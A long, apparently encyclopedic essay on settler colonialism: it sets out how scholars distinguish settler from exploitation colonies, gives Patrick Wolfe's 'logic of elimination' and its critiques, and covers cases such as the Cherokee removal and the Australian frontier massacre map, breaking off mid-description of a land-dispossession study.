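# Settler colonialism: replacing a population rather than exploiting its labour

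## Two kinds of colony and how scholars came to separate them

Settler colonialism is a form of colonisation in which newcomers stay, found their own political order and replace the society already living there. Historians distinguish it from exploitation colonialism, sometimes called franchise colonialism, in which a small ruling group profits from the labour and produce of the native population. In this literature, "native" means the people living in a place when colonisers arrive, while "Indigenous" is usually kept for their descendants today. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States are the standard examples of settler colonies, and British India and the Dutch East Indies are standard examples of exploitation colonies.

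The encyclopaedia entry *Colonies* defines a colony, strictly speaking, as a settlement of people beyond the borders of their home nation, usually on land they regarded as empty or barbarous. In ordinary usage, the word also covered overseas territories that Europeans ruled but hardly settled. In practice, the two kinds of colony differ in what the colonisers need. A government that lives off a harvest needs people to bring it in, whereas a sheep farmer who wants pasture can manage without the people already using it and may well regard them as an obstacle.

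### Java and Victoria

The Dutch had held parts of Java since the early seventeenth century. In 1830, when the Dutch treasury badly needed money, Governor-General Johannes van den Bosch introduced the Cultivation System. The rules required each village to set aside a fifth of its fields for a crop that the government could sell in Europe, such as sugar or indigo, and people without suitable land owed about 66 days of work a year instead. Officials often took more. Coffee, grown mostly in the hills, earned the most. The government bought the crops at prices it set, and a state-backed trading company shipped them to the Netherlands for auction. By the 1850s the proceeds made up about a third of Dutch state revenue.

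Few Dutch people had to move to Java for this. The Europeans there were mainly officials, soldiers, traders and sugar contractors. They numbered in the low tens of thousands at mid-century, among roughly ten million Javanese, and that count included many people of mixed descent whom the administration classed as European. Javanese regents and village heads did most of the day-to-day coercion and received a percentage of the crop for it.

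Official counts of Java's native population rose from about 7 million in 1830 to about 16 million in 1870, but the early counts were almost certainly too low, so the true growth was slower. It was also unsteady, and famine around 1850 emptied whole districts of central Java as people died or fled. In 1870 the Javanese were still the overwhelming majority, on land they farmed themselves.

In Victoria, in south-east Australia, the colonists wanted land rather than labour. They crossed from Tasmania in 1835 to Port Phillip, the bay on which Melbourne now stands, in search of sheep pasture. One of them, John Batman, drew up a treaty under which Aboriginal elders supposedly transferred about 600,000 acres in return for goods such as blankets, knives and flour. Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, declared the treaty void within months because he considered the land the Crown's and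 not the elders' to sell.

That did not keep the settlers out. A count in 1836 found fewer than 200 colonists. By 1851 there were about 77,000, with some six million sheep, and the gold rush then raised the number of colonists past half a million within ten years. The first arrivals wanted grass and water, and later ones wanted farms, town lots and gold. They mainly wanted Aboriginal people to keep away from the sheep runs. Some pastoralists did hire Aboriginal shepherds and stockmen, especially once white workers had left for the goldfields, but the colony's economy never depended on them.

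Estimates of Victoria's Aboriginal population in 1835, already reduced by smallpox epidemics, often start at around 10,000. A colonial count of 1853 gives about 1,900. Introduced disease probably caused the largest share of the deaths. Settlers also killed many people, sheep ate out the yam daisy, whose root had been a staple food, and very few children were born.

Despite these numbers, exploitation is not necessarily the gentler arrangement. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned privately from 1885 to 1908, managers terrorised people into working, and the historian Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, cites a death toll between several hundred thousand and millions. He grants that colonial governments had an interest in keeping natives alive, mainly for their labour. But rulers who value people only as labour can also treat them as expendable, and forced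 work on roads and plantations killed people even though nobody intended their deaths. The distinction therefore rests on whether the colonisers' gains depend on native people staying where they are and working, not on how many die.

### Classifications before the 1990s

Schayegh traces the phrase "settler colonialism" to the 1920s, when it distinguished between the British colonies of South Australia, which free settlers had founded, and New South Wales, which began with convicts. The phrase did not at first refer to native people.

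Sorting colonies into types is older still, and it began as advice to colonisers. Paul Leroy-Beaulieu, a French liberal economist who campaigned for overseas expansion after his country's defeat by Prussia, published *De la colonisation chez les peuples modernes* in 1874. He divided colonies into trading posts, agricultural colonies of settlement and plantation colonies, also called colonies of exploitation. In French, *exploitation* is the everyday word for working a farm or a mine, so the label was not a criticism. Java was already the textbook colony of exploitation and Australia the textbook colony of settlement, and Benoît Malbranque uses them that way in his preface to a 2026 volume of extracts from the book.

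Algeria troubled Leroy-Beaulieu because neither approach worked there. He wrote that other nations had settled vacant or thinly populated countries, whereas France in 1830 had seized land that a large population occupied, farmed and defended. He wanted Europeans to acquire 100,000 hectares a year from the native population, preferably by voluntary sale, and he called the existing practice of expropriation theft. He also thought Europeans would always be a minority there. Throughout his scheme, Leroy-Beaulieu views territory from the perspective of the people acquiring it, and he treats native society as a matter of density and resistance, which make settlement easier or harder.

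Nearly a century later, the purpose of such classifications had changed because the empires were breaking up. Fayez Sayegh, a Palestinian scholar and diplomat, published *Zionist Colonialism in Palestine* in Beirut in 1965. He argued that European colonisers elsewhere had mostly come to profit from native populations and could live alongside them on those terms. Zionist settlers wanted a state and a society of their own, which Sayegh held was incompatible with the native population remaining in the country. He wrote as a party to the conflict, and whether the category fits Israel remains one of the most bitterly disputed questions in the subject. But his classification, unlike Leroy-Beaulieu's, separated colonies by what their founders' aims implied for the people already there.

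D. K. Fieldhouse, a British historian of empire, took a more detached approach a year later in *The Colonial Empires*. The article *Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism* (2023) points out that Fieldhouse declined to define either colonialism or imperialism. He instead described types of colony, largely by who lived in them and in what proportions. In colonies of "pure settlement", such as those of New England, Europeans made up nearly the whole of colonial society. In "mixed" colonies, as in much of Spanish America, a substantial settler minority lived among a large native population and used its labour. A third type, the plantation colonies of the Caribbean, relied on imported slaves. In colonies of occupation, above all India, a small number of Europeans governed. This scheme accommodates awkward cases better than a two-way division, but it classifies colonies by the populations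 that resulted and doesn't explain why so few native people were left in New England.

George Fredrickson, an American historian who spent much of his career comparing the United States with South Africa, reworked these types in the 1980s to explain why white supremacy had taken such different forms in the two countries. He came close to turning the typology into a causal claim, because a good part of his answer was economic and rested on whether colonists mainly wanted native land or also wanted native people to work it.

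Donald Denoon came closest to founding a field. Born in Britain and raised in South Africa, he taught at the University of Papua New Guinea from 1971 to 1982. According to Schayegh, students' questions about Australia led him to propose settler colonialism as a separate category in 1979. His book *Settler Capitalism* (1983) compares Argentina, Uruguay, Chile, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. The first three had never been British settler colonies, but Denoon thought all six belonged together because their economies had developed in dependence on British markets and capital. His account explained how settler societies supported themselves but gave native people little part, and in 1995 he conceded that he had understated how much they had shaped events. Schayegh suggests that the book's economic emphasis and its South American half kept it from becoming as influential as the work that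 followed.

### Mabo and the making of a field

The work that followed came out of Australian politics. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, went to court to establish that they owned their land. The High Court of Australia agreed with them in June 1992, by six to one. Until then Australian law had treated the Crown as full owner of all land from the moment it claimed sovereignty, the position Bourke had taken against Batman's treaty. The judges in *Mabo v Queensland* held that native title could survive that moment if the claimants had kept up their connection with the land under their own laws and customs, and if no government had since extinguished the title, for instance by granting the land to a settler as freehold. Parliament turned the ruling into legislation with the Native Title Act of 1993, which set up a procedure for claims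 and confirmed earlier land grants that the ruling had put in doubt.

Many Australians saw the ruling as the end of a long injustice, but Patrick Wolfe, a British-born scholar working in Melbourne, did not. He had trained at the London School of Economics in a Marxist anthropology that looked for lasting structures beneath changing policies, and he saw such a structure here. In Schayegh's summary, Wolfe held that the ruling was partial and that it bound Aboriginal people more tightly into a settler order by prescribing how they could claim their own land. The requirement to show a continuous connection to the land works against the people whom settlers had dispossessed most thoroughly. The Yorta Yorta, for example, whose country lies along the Murray River on Victoria's northern border, lost their claim in the High Court in 2002, after a trial judge had found that their ancestors had stopped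 living by their traditional laws and customs in the nineteenth century.

If recognition itself could confirm the loss, dispossession was hard to describe as a single event that had ended. Wolfe argued, in work published from 1994, that settler societies have a lasting tendency to eliminate native societies, and that this sets them apart from colonies built on native labour.

Schayegh looks to the politics of Indigenous movements to explain why this idea took hold in Australia in that decade. From the 1960s activists in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States watched one another and borrowed methods, such as a strike for equal pay by Gurindji stockmen in 1966, a protest "embassy" of tents facing the parliament in Canberra in 1972, and a Maori march to Wellington in 1975. They also led the first international Indigenous organisations and dominated the early lobbying at the United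 Nations, where Latin American movements became fully visible only in the 1990s. Scholars in the four countries therefore had a ready-made set of comparable cases. Schayegh thinks the field's selection of countries owes more to this history, and to the post-war influence of the United States and the former British dominions, than to how typical those countries are. The claim about Mabo is firm because Wolfe was responding to it directly, while the wider claim is plausible but harder to prove because it is inferred from timing.

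Lorenzo Veracini, an Italian-born historian also working in Australia, did the most to turn the idea into an academic field. He wrote introductory books from the mid-2000s onwards and edited a large handbook with Edward Cavanagh. The two also founded the blog and journal *Settler Colonial Studies* in Melbourne, in 2010 according to Maunu's *Digital Resources for Settler Colonialism, Effects on Indigenous peoples*. The journal's first volume followed in 2011. In a 2013 statement, which Maunu reproduces, the two editors declared that "settler colonialism is not colonialism", but allowed that settlers may use native labour for a time and that the two forms often overlap.

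Veracini distinguished colonialism from settler colonialism more sharply than Wolfe had. He argued that colonialism carries an unequal relationship between rulers and ruled from one generation to the next, which requires both groups, while settler colonialism carries on the settler population, which can continue without the Indigenous one. He also argued that colonial rule keeps the colony distinct from the home country, whereas settlers tend towards independence, which ends that distinction. Veracini treated some people, such as slaves and indentured workers, as belonging to neither side, but Wolfe counted everyone who was not Indigenous as a settler in structural terms, even those brought by force.

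The institution-building had its critics. Indigenous Studies scholars pointed out that they had been doing related work since the 1980s, and some objected to histories of the subject that centred on white men. In 2017 all the journal's founding editors except Veracini left, with concerns about its direction. They included Cavanagh, who had moved from managing editor to the advisory board in 2015. That same year, a historian of Native New England whaling complained in an essay for the American Historical Association that settler colonial theory had become "dogma" in her field. Her research had led her to many places that experienced colonialism without an influx of settlers, and she objected that theorists divided settler colonialism ever more finely while treating all other colonialism as a single category. Her complaint is fair against anyone who uses only two categories, but Leroy-Beaulieu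 used three and Fieldhouse used more.

### Which colonies count

Scholars also disagree about which colonies count as settler colonies. Most scholars within settler colonial studies count, in principle, only places where settlers became the majority and won independence. By that test, the settler colonies are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and arguably Israel. Most historians also include colonies where settlers remained a privileged minority, such as Algeria, Kenya and South Africa. Wolfe called South Africa a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony, but specialists on the country have disputed this.

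The narrow definition has shaped what scholars study. Schayegh counted the 243 articles that *Settler Colonial Studies* published from 2011 to 2021. About 84 per cent dealt with the five countries on the narrow list, and only nine were about Algeria alone. Roughly three-fifths focused on the period since 1990.

The narrow version can be defended. A society in which newcomers make up nearly the whole population differs from one in which they govern a native majority, and it is much harder to undo. Most of the settlers of Algeria left around independence in 1962, but a comparable departure from Australia is unimaginable. Veracini argues that although actual colonies always mix the two forms, the distinction is still useful for analysing them.

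Schayegh objects that the definition depends on whether settlers succeeded. Over a million settlers in Algeria and several hundred thousand in Angola farmed, traded and pursued political aims much like those of Australians or Canadians before independence. Because they never became a majority, the theory leaves them out. He adds that if native people again became the majority in one of the core countries, or took power there, the outcome-based test would make that country less worth studying as a settler colony, even though its past would be the same.

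The objection is strongest for research into why settlers replaced native populations. Such research needs to compare the places where this happened with colonies where settlers came to stay but did not replace the native population, and a definition limited to cases of replacement leaves those out. The wider definition includes these minority colonies, in most of which the settlers depended on native workers.

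## Wolfe's argument that settlers eliminate rather than exploit

Wolfe (1999), in *Settler Colonialism and the Transformation of Anthropology*, asked what happens when colonisers don't need native labour at all. He complained that the best-known critics of colonialism had generalised from places where a foreign minority lived off a native majority. Amílcar Cabral, who led the war against Portuguese rule in Guinea-Bissau, had reasoned that colonisers who exterminated the natives would defeat their own purpose, because they would have nobody left to dominate. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian revolution, had treated the colonist as dispensable. Wolfe allowed that these views made sense in parts of Africa in the 1960s.

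Wolfe argued that settlers come for territory. The people already living there are in the way even if they never resist, because, as the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose put it, all they have to do to obstruct settlement is stay at home. Their labour gives the settlers no strong reason to keep them. A settler society therefore works to dissolve native society and replace it with its own, and continues for as long as native people have a claim to the land. Wolfe called this tendency the logic of elimination.

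### Why land, and why not labour

*Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006), now the field's central text with about 2,500 Scopus citations, traced settlers' constant need for more land mainly to farming. Wolfe argued that miners move on when the gold runs out, whereas farms stay in place and feed more people per acre than hunting does. A colony of farmers can therefore keep taking in immigrants, many of whom had no land in Europe and want farms of their own. Their crops and livestock crowd out the plants and game that native people live on. Native people must then either depend on the settlers or raid their herds, and settlers use the raids as an excuse to kill them.

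The claim about labour is less obvious, since newly arrived colonists usually try to put native people to work. Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, gave several reasons why most give up. Native people who run away have relatives and familiar country to run to. Many died of diseases that Africans, after centuries of contact with Europe, were better able to survive. Settlers who rely on the labour of the people whose land they are taking also give those people leverage over the colony.

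Settlers tended to blame the failure of native labour on laziness, but Wolfe noticed that this supposed laziness depended on where the natives were. In Fiji, colonists considered the islanders unfit for plantation work and brought in indentured workers from India. In Queensland, sugar planters worked Pacific Islanders hard to avoid relying on local Aboriginal people. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, even advised the French crown to exchange Louisiana Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. The Indians could not easily run home from an island, and fear of the surrounding Indians would keep the Africans from running away in Louisiana.

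Settlers sometimes made native labour dispensable at their own expense. In early twentieth-century Palestine, Zionist organisations campaigned for the "conquest of labour", pressing Jewish employers not to hire Arabs, although Arabs worked for lower wages. Wolfe also acknowledged exceptions to the claim that settlers could dispense with native labour, including mining in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry. The Andean exception is very large, because silver from the region helped to finance the Spanish empire for more than two centuries. It is therefore better to treat dispensable native labour as a feature of some colonies than as part of the definition of settlement.

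Elimination doesn't require a plan. European governments claimed sovereignty over North American land by right of discovery and left native nations a right of occupancy, which those nations could sell only to the government that claimed the land. A nation that didn't want to sell could legally stay, but squatters and prospectors moved in before the law allowed it and made life unbearable. Officials deplored the disorder, then confirmed its results. Wolfe quoted the historian Harvey Rosenthal's remark that "the American right to buy always superseded the Indian right not to sell", and he regarded the squatters as the colonial state's main means of expansion.

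### Dissolving one society and building another

For Wolfe, elimination has a negative side, in which settlers break up native society, and a positive side, in which they build their own society on its land. Neither term is a moral judgement. Wolfe saw the same two parts in the work of Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944. Lemkin had described genocide as the destruction of one group's way of life followed by the imposition of the oppressor's.

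Wolfe counted citizenship, conversion to Christianity, boarding schools and the division of communal land into private plots among the "positive" outcomes of elimination, though reformers have presented such measures as benefits. People could survive all of them, and some wanted them, but each tends to leave fewer people who belong to a separate society with its own land. *A Structure, Not an Event*, a later essay, describes what is eliminated as "the native as native".

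Wolfe's most quoted sentence is that "invasion is a structure not an event". He meant that elimination continues after the shooting stops, through the institutions settlers build on the land, such as property law, immigration policy and official rules about who counts as native. British officials went home when India became independent, but the colonisers of Australia had come to stay. In the United States, once the frontier had closed and the government had nowhere left to send Native people, it turned to absorbing them into white society, which Wolfe saw as a new method with the same purpose.

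Wolfe also thought that settler societies keep responding to the Indigenous claim to the land that they have overridden. In Victoria, white residents fought against restoring the Aboriginal name Gariwerd to the Grampians, a mountain range named after one in Scotland. Yet Australian airlines, sports teams and public buildings display Aboriginal designs because, in his view, a nation that wants to look different from Britain has few other symbols to use.

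### Elimination and genocide

Wolfe held that settler colonialism is "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Under the United Nations convention of 1948, genocide means killing, preventing births, forcibly transferring children or certain other acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia committed such acts but were not settlers. In Fiji, by contrast, Wolfe thought native society had managed to accommodate the settlers, though it was harmed in the process.

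The logic of elimination requires the owners of the land to stop being its owners, "but not in any particular way". Killing is one way, but Wolfe argued that assimilation can be more effective, because a massacre openly violates the rule of law on which settler societies pride themselves.

Wolfe argued that people had some protection from elimination when colonisers needed their labour. He agreed with the genocide scholar Colin Tatz that apartheid South Africa did not commit genocide, since white South Africans could not have run their economy without African workers. He extended the point to American slavery, arguing that owners brutalised enslaved people but seldom destroyed them, because they were valuable property.

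One objection is that settlers killed native people for being on the land rather than for being who they were, so many frontier killings were not genocide. Wolfe replied that for Indigenous people the two cannot be separated, because a people's identity is tied to its country, and because the settlers treated everyone they called an Indian as an obstacle. This reply is convincing for attacks on whole communities but weaker as a general rule, since it would make almost any killing over land an attack on a people as such.

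Wolfe also blurred his own distinction between elimination and genocide. In the same article he wrote that Richard Pratt, who founded the Carlisle boarding school to turn Indian children into Americans, practised genocide just as General Philip Sheridan did in the wars on the Plains. He avoided the term "cultural genocide" because he thought people would take it to mean something less than genocide, and suggested "structural genocide" instead. But if the school was genocidal, so were many of the measures he had listed as elimination without killing, which leaves little difference between the two concepts. It is clearer to use "elimination" for an outcome that benefits settlers, whatever anyone intended, and to keep "genocide" for acts that meet the Genocide Convention's test of intent.

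### Two ways of counting ancestry

To support his theory, Wolfe compared racial rules in the United States, which he thought reflected what white people wanted from each group. Slave owners gained from every child born into slavery. From 1662 Virginia gave a child the legal status of its mother, so a planter who fathered a child with an enslaved woman added to his property. Other colonies adopted the same rule. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, even though Congress had banned the import of enslaved people from 1808.

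An Indian child, by contrast, was another person with a claim to land. White parentage therefore made someone less Indian, or a "half-breed", as people said at the time. Officials later recorded fractions of Indian ancestry, known as blood quantum, to decide what each person qualified for. Under the "one-drop rule", any African ancestry made a person Black, so marriage to outsiders did not shrink that category as it did the Indian one.

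Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 contains both rules. It denied white status to anybody with a trace of non-white ancestry, but it made an exception for people who were one-sixteenth Indian or less, partly because some leading white families claimed descent from Pocahontas. The state registrar, Walter Plecker, then told clerks to record most of Virginia's Indians as "colored", on the grounds that they had some African ancestry. The state could thus count people with a little Indian ancestry as white and Indians with a little African ancestry as Black, which reduced the number of Indians in its records.

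Wolfe, in *Land, Labor, and Difference* (2001), compared African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Australian Aborigines. Australia fits the theory well. Its early forced labourers were British convicts, and its officials hoped to make Aboriginal people white over the generations. In 1937 A. O. Neville, who ran Aboriginal affairs in Western Australia, asked whether the country would have a million Black people or merge them into the white community and eventually forget that there had ever been any Aborigines.

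The need for labour can't by itself explain the one-drop rule. Brazil imported many times more enslaved Africans than the United States did, and the child of an enslaved mother was a slave there too. Yet Brazilians recognised a range of intermediate colours, and a person of mixed ancestry could stop counting as Black.

The timing of the one-drop rule is also a difficulty for Wolfe's argument, because southern states wrote it into law mainly between 1910 and 1930, when it could no longer add anybody to a slave workforce. Wolfe described the rule as the full development of older slave law after slavery had ended. But he wrote that the older law enslaved any child with one slave parent, when in fact a free mother's child was normally free. The one-drop rule served segregation, which kept Black labour cheap and Black voters away from the polls, but this link to exploitation was less direct than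 the link between slave law and a planter's wealth.

The part of the comparison about land holds up better, but blood quantum persists partly because many tribes now use it to define their own membership, though federal officials had put it into the constitutions they approved for tribes after 1934.

### The Cherokee removal

If settlers had mainly objected to native people as savages, the Cherokee should have been safe. By the 1820s they were successful farmers in Georgia and the neighbouring states, and some owned plantations and Black slaves. They had their own writing system and soon a newspaper in it, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution that closely resembled that of the United States.

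Georgia responded by declaring that its own laws applied in Cherokee country. Prospectors poured in after gold was found there, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835 against the elected government's wishes. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee who had not already left and confined them in stockades before the journey beyond the Mississippi, known as the Trail of Tears. About 16,000 people made the journey, and a common but uncertain estimate is that 4,000 died.

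Wolfe quotes an account of the round-up in which soldiers with bayonets appear at the door while families are eating. Looters follow close behind, burning houses, driving off cattle and digging up graves for the silver buried with the dead.

Wolfe argued that Cherokee farms, slaves and laws provoked Georgia because they were signs that the Cherokee would stay. Justice William Johnson of the Supreme Court made much the same connection in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831). He wrote that hunters could be expected to move on when the game ran out, but that there would be no hope of a more settled people leaving.

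Georgia had been pressing for Cherokee land since at least 1802, when the federal government promised to buy out Indian claims in the state in return for Georgia's western territory. The Cherokee constitution made this long dispute urgent because in it the Cherokee made clear that they did not intend to sell. This history doesn't show that the Cherokee lost their land because they had become farmers. It is hard to reconcile with any explanation of removal based on cultural difference, and it supports Wolfe's view that the demand for land came first.

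Wolfe also compared two chiefs, John Ross of the Cherokee and Greenwood LeFlore of the Choctaw, who were both wealthy and well connected and had white fathers. Ross opposed removal, lost his plantation and went west with his people, and his wife died on the way. LeFlore signed a removal treaty on behalf of the Choctaw in 1830, stayed in Mississippi as a US citizen and went into state politics.

Thousands of Choctaw without LeFlore's advantages also stayed, under a clause that offered individual plots to people who became citizens. Wolfe concluded that the authorities could accept Choctaw individuals who owned separate plots and might sell them, but not a Choctaw nation that owned land in common. However, the federal agent failed to register most of the individuals' claims, and white buyers and squatters took much of the land.

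Wolfe cites the historian Ronald Takaki's estimate that whites uprooted some 70,000 people from five south-eastern nations, then moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people into the region to grow cotton.

### What people can do without labour to withhold

Native people in a settler colony cannot threaten the colonisers by stopping work, as native workers could in a colony like Cabral's Guinea-Bissau, because the settlers do not need them. In 1999 Wolfe inferred that the sanctions left to native people are ideological, and wrote that in the most extreme cases "for the native ideology is all there is". They can dispute the settlers' right to the land and refuse to be assimilated, which keeps alive a claim that the settlers would like to see lapse.

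Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, objects that this doesn't follow. The absence of a labour relationship shows only that one kind of pressure is missing, not that ideas must take its place. Davies thinks Wolfe jumped to ideology because he had no economic account of settler society beyond the question of who works for whom. Davies points out that by 2006 Wolfe was relying instead on "primitive accumulation", Karl Marx's term for the process that prepared the way for capitalism by separating people from their land and other means of living.

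Wolfe's own evidence supports the objection. He observed in 2006 that Indian nations obtained treaties because they could shift alliances among the British, French, Spanish and other powers, whereas Aboriginal Australians, who faced only the British, obtained no recognition of their land rights. These alliances gave Indian nations leverage that depended on neither labour nor ideology. Military force has also worked at times. After two years of attacks by the Lakota and their allies, the United States agreed in 1868 to abandon its forts on the Bozeman Trail, a road through their hunting grounds to the Montana goldfields. In February 2020 Indigenous protesters and their supporters blocked railway lines in Canada in solidarity with Wet'suwet'en chiefs who opposed a gas pipeline. The blockades stopped much of the country's rail traffic for weeks, but the company still finished the pipeline.

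Wolfe correctly identified the loss of the power to strike, but he underestimated the other forms of power that remained. The loss matters a great deal because a strike needs no outside ally and hurts the employer at once. The alternatives depend more on circumstances, such as a rival empire, difficult terrain, a vulnerable railway or a sympathetic court. The Lakota won their treaty in 1868, but within a decade the US government had taken the Black Hills from them.

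### What would count against the theory

The list of measures counted as elimination is so long that it can seem to include everything a settler government might do. It includes killing native people and making them citizens, as well as opposing policies such as confining them to reservations and assimilating them. Wolfe added multiculturalism, on the grounds that it reduces native people to one minority among many. Veracini distinguishes 26 kinds of "transfer", his word for the ways settlers make native people disappear. Schayegh quotes the Australian historian Tim Rowse, who observed that Wolfe had been refining his formula since 1994 and did not necessarily mean physical extermination.

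The 2020 case *McGirt v. Oklahoma* shows how hard it can be to test Wolfe's theory. The US Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, and state courts soon applied the same reasoning to the land where the Cherokee had settled after their removal. Oklahoma lost much of its power to prosecute Native defendants on these lands, although no private land changed hands. The ruling can be read as a defeat for elimination or, as Wolfe read the Mabo judgment, as a settler court granting recognition on its own terms. If both readings are always available, no ruling could count as evidence against the theory.

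Wolfe's argument can be tested if we first define what elimination reduces, for example how much land a native people holds and how far it governs itself there. By that measure, dividing tribal land into saleable plots was eliminatory, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* was a modest reversal. Granting citizenship would count only where people had to give up land or membership to get it, as the Choctaw did in 1830. Some policies on Wolfe's list would no longer count as elimination, but calling the rest eliminatory would be a claim about settler societies that we could check.

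Wolfe originally derived elimination from the settlers' wish for land. Davies shows that later writing in the field, and some of Wolfe's own, tends to treat elimination as the starting point. If land is the cause, pressure on native people should rise when settlers find a new use for native territory and ease where settlers don't want it, but if the cause is a will to eliminate, we can predict very little about when or where the pressure will change.

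Fiji is a hard case for the land-based version of the argument. Wolfe called it a settler-colonial site, yet from the 1870s British governors stopped most land sales there and left more than four-fifths of the country in Fijian hands. A defender could reply that Fiji had few settlers and that its sugar planters could import Indian workers, but a complete theory would then have to include the number of settlers and the policy of the imperial government as part of the explanation.

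Wolfe thought that the need for people's labour protects them, so he predicted that they would be in more danger when that need declined. In 2006 he cited Israel's falling reliance on Palestinian workers as an ominous example, and the spread of lynching in the American South after emancipation as a past one. These claims could turn out to be wrong, which makes them more useful than the claim that every policy is secretly the same.

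### Events, and people who fit neither side

Schayegh criticises the field for defining settler colonies by their success. He further argues that its scholars have treated events as mere illustrations of a structure when events also make and change it, and he uses the last years of French Algeria to show this.

On 20 August 1955 the National Liberation Front, which was fighting for independence, organised attacks around the town of Philippeville. At El-Halia, a nearby mining settlement, Algerian workers killed 37 Europeans, ten of them children, including people they had known for years. French soldiers and settler militias killed thousands of Muslims in revenge. The massacre convinced many settlers that they had to unite against Muslims, and the reprisals left moderate Muslim politicians little room to act. Settler rule had lasted over a century, but the structure alone cannot explain why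 it collapsed when it did. The American historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker have proposed replacing Wolfe's phrase with "a process, not a structure or an event".

Wolfe aimed the phrase at Australians who thought dispossession was over, and he did not claim that nothing changes. He explained the shift from removal to assimilation when the frontier closed well, but that was a change of method within a settler society that survived. He offered no comparable account of how a settler society ends, and Algeria shows that the theory needs one.

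Critics have also attacked Wolfe's division of everyone in a settler colony into natives and settlers. He answered them in a 2013 essay, "Recuperating Binarism". In the passage that Schayegh quotes, Wolfe argues that the opposition is structural and doesn't depend on anybody's will. Enslaved people did not choose to come, but their presence was still part of the process that dispossessed native people. In *The Settler Complex*, a volume of essays he edited, Wolfe (2016) went further and asked whether non-Native scholars who reject the division are adopting a colonising perspective.

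That question may be fair about some scholars' motives, but it doesn't show that the division is right, and a theory that attributes disagreement to the critic's position is harder to correct. The structural argument is better. Enslaved workers made it profitable to clear the South-East of its native nations, whatever the workers wanted. Nor did Wolfe equate their situation with that of their owners. He described African Americans and Native Americans as two colonised peoples whom whites had forced into complementary roles, and he acknowledged that some Indians had owned slaves.

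The labels "native" and "settler" still obscure a good deal about power. Cherokee slaveholders took enslaved Black people west with them on the Trail of Tears. Wolfe's scheme classes the slaveholders as natives and the people they enslaved as settlers. This correctly identifies whose land Georgia had taken, but it doesn't show that the slaveholders held power over the people they enslaved.

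## The means of elimination and their limits

Settlers have killed native people, deported them, confined them, divided their land, taken their children and changed the legal definition of who they were. Wolfe's theory depends on these different acts having a common effect. Killing reduces the native population, while the other methods mainly reduce the land a people holds or the number of people officially counted as members, both of which can fall even as the population grows.

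### Killing on the Australian frontier

The most careful count of frontier killing covers Australia, where a team at the University of Newcastle mapped massacres committed between 1788 and 1930. The team counted an attack as a massacre if the attackers deliberately killed at least six people who had little means of defending themselves. It chose six because Aboriginal people often lived in groups of about twenty, and a group that lost six members at once struggled to find food or defend itself. The survivors often had to join another group or surrender to the colonists.

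The final version of the massacre map, from February 2025, records 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. According to SBS's *The massacre map's research into colonial-era violence*, 10,374 of the dead were Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Thirteen of the massacres were of colonists and killed 160 people. Nearly all of these led to massive reprisals.

In June 1838, stockmen at Myall Creek, a cattle station in northern New South Wales, tied together about 28 Wirrayaraay people, led them away and killed them. Most were women, children and old men. A station manager reported the crime, and the colony hanged seven of the attackers after a second trial. The Newcastle team found no other Australian frontier massacre for which attackers were hanged. Later killers hid their crimes more carefully, so the best testimony often dates from decades afterwards, when nobody still feared arrest.

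Late testimony can be wrong, and the team corrected the map repeatedly. The University of Newcastle's *Updates and Changes* reports that the team withdrew seven sites after the 2019 release, some because the sources were unreliable, and lowered the toll for a massacre at Tarrone Station in Victoria from 24 to 9. Between the 2022 version and the last one, the number of sites rose by 17 but the number of dead fell by 600, because the team had cut a few very large estimates that rested on weak evidence. The total is still a minimum, since it leaves out killings of fewer than six people. Historians' estimates of all frontier deaths range from about 20,000 to several times that.

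The dates and places of the massacres are more relevant to Wolfe's argument than the total. Massacres peaked in Tasmania in the 1820s, across the southern colonies in the 1840s and in Queensland in the 1860s and 1870s, then continued in the Northern Territory and the Kimberley, in the far north-west, until the late 1920s. The killing spread with sheep and cattle grazing. Many attackers were avenging a dead settler or speared livestock, but others were clearing people from land before a station opened there. Police, soldiers or other government agents took part in about half of the massacres, which supports Wolfe's view that colonial governments expanded through frontier violence even while they deplored it.

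### Removal and the loss of land

The United States deported whole peoples on a larger scale than the Australian colonies ever did, partly because for much of the nineteenth century it had western land to send them to. It moved the Cherokee west to this land in 1838, and later moved some of the Modoc east to it, over an even greater distance.

The Modoc lived in the Klamath Basin, on what is now the California-Oregon border. In 1864 they ceded most of their land and agreed to move to a reservation dominated by the Klamath, their old rivals. A band under Kintpuash, whom settlers called Captain Jack, soon went home. When the army came to return them to the reservation in 1872, fifty or sixty fighters held out for months in the lava beds near Tule Lake, and during peace talks they killed the general who commanded the troops. The army hanged Kintpuash and three others, then sent about 150 of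 his people by train to Indian Territory, now Oklahoma.

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) put the distance between the two Modoc homelands at 2,565 km. They wanted to replace scattered case studies with an estimate for every tribe they could document in the contiguous United States. They used treaties, land-claims rulings, federal maps and tribes' own publications to work out the earliest recorded location of each people. Native boundaries had overlapped and shifted with the seasons, so the researchers didn't try to draw them. They counted a whole county as part of a tribe's historical land if the tribe had held any territory in it. For present-day land, they used the Census Bureau's much finer maps of reservations and other tribal areas.

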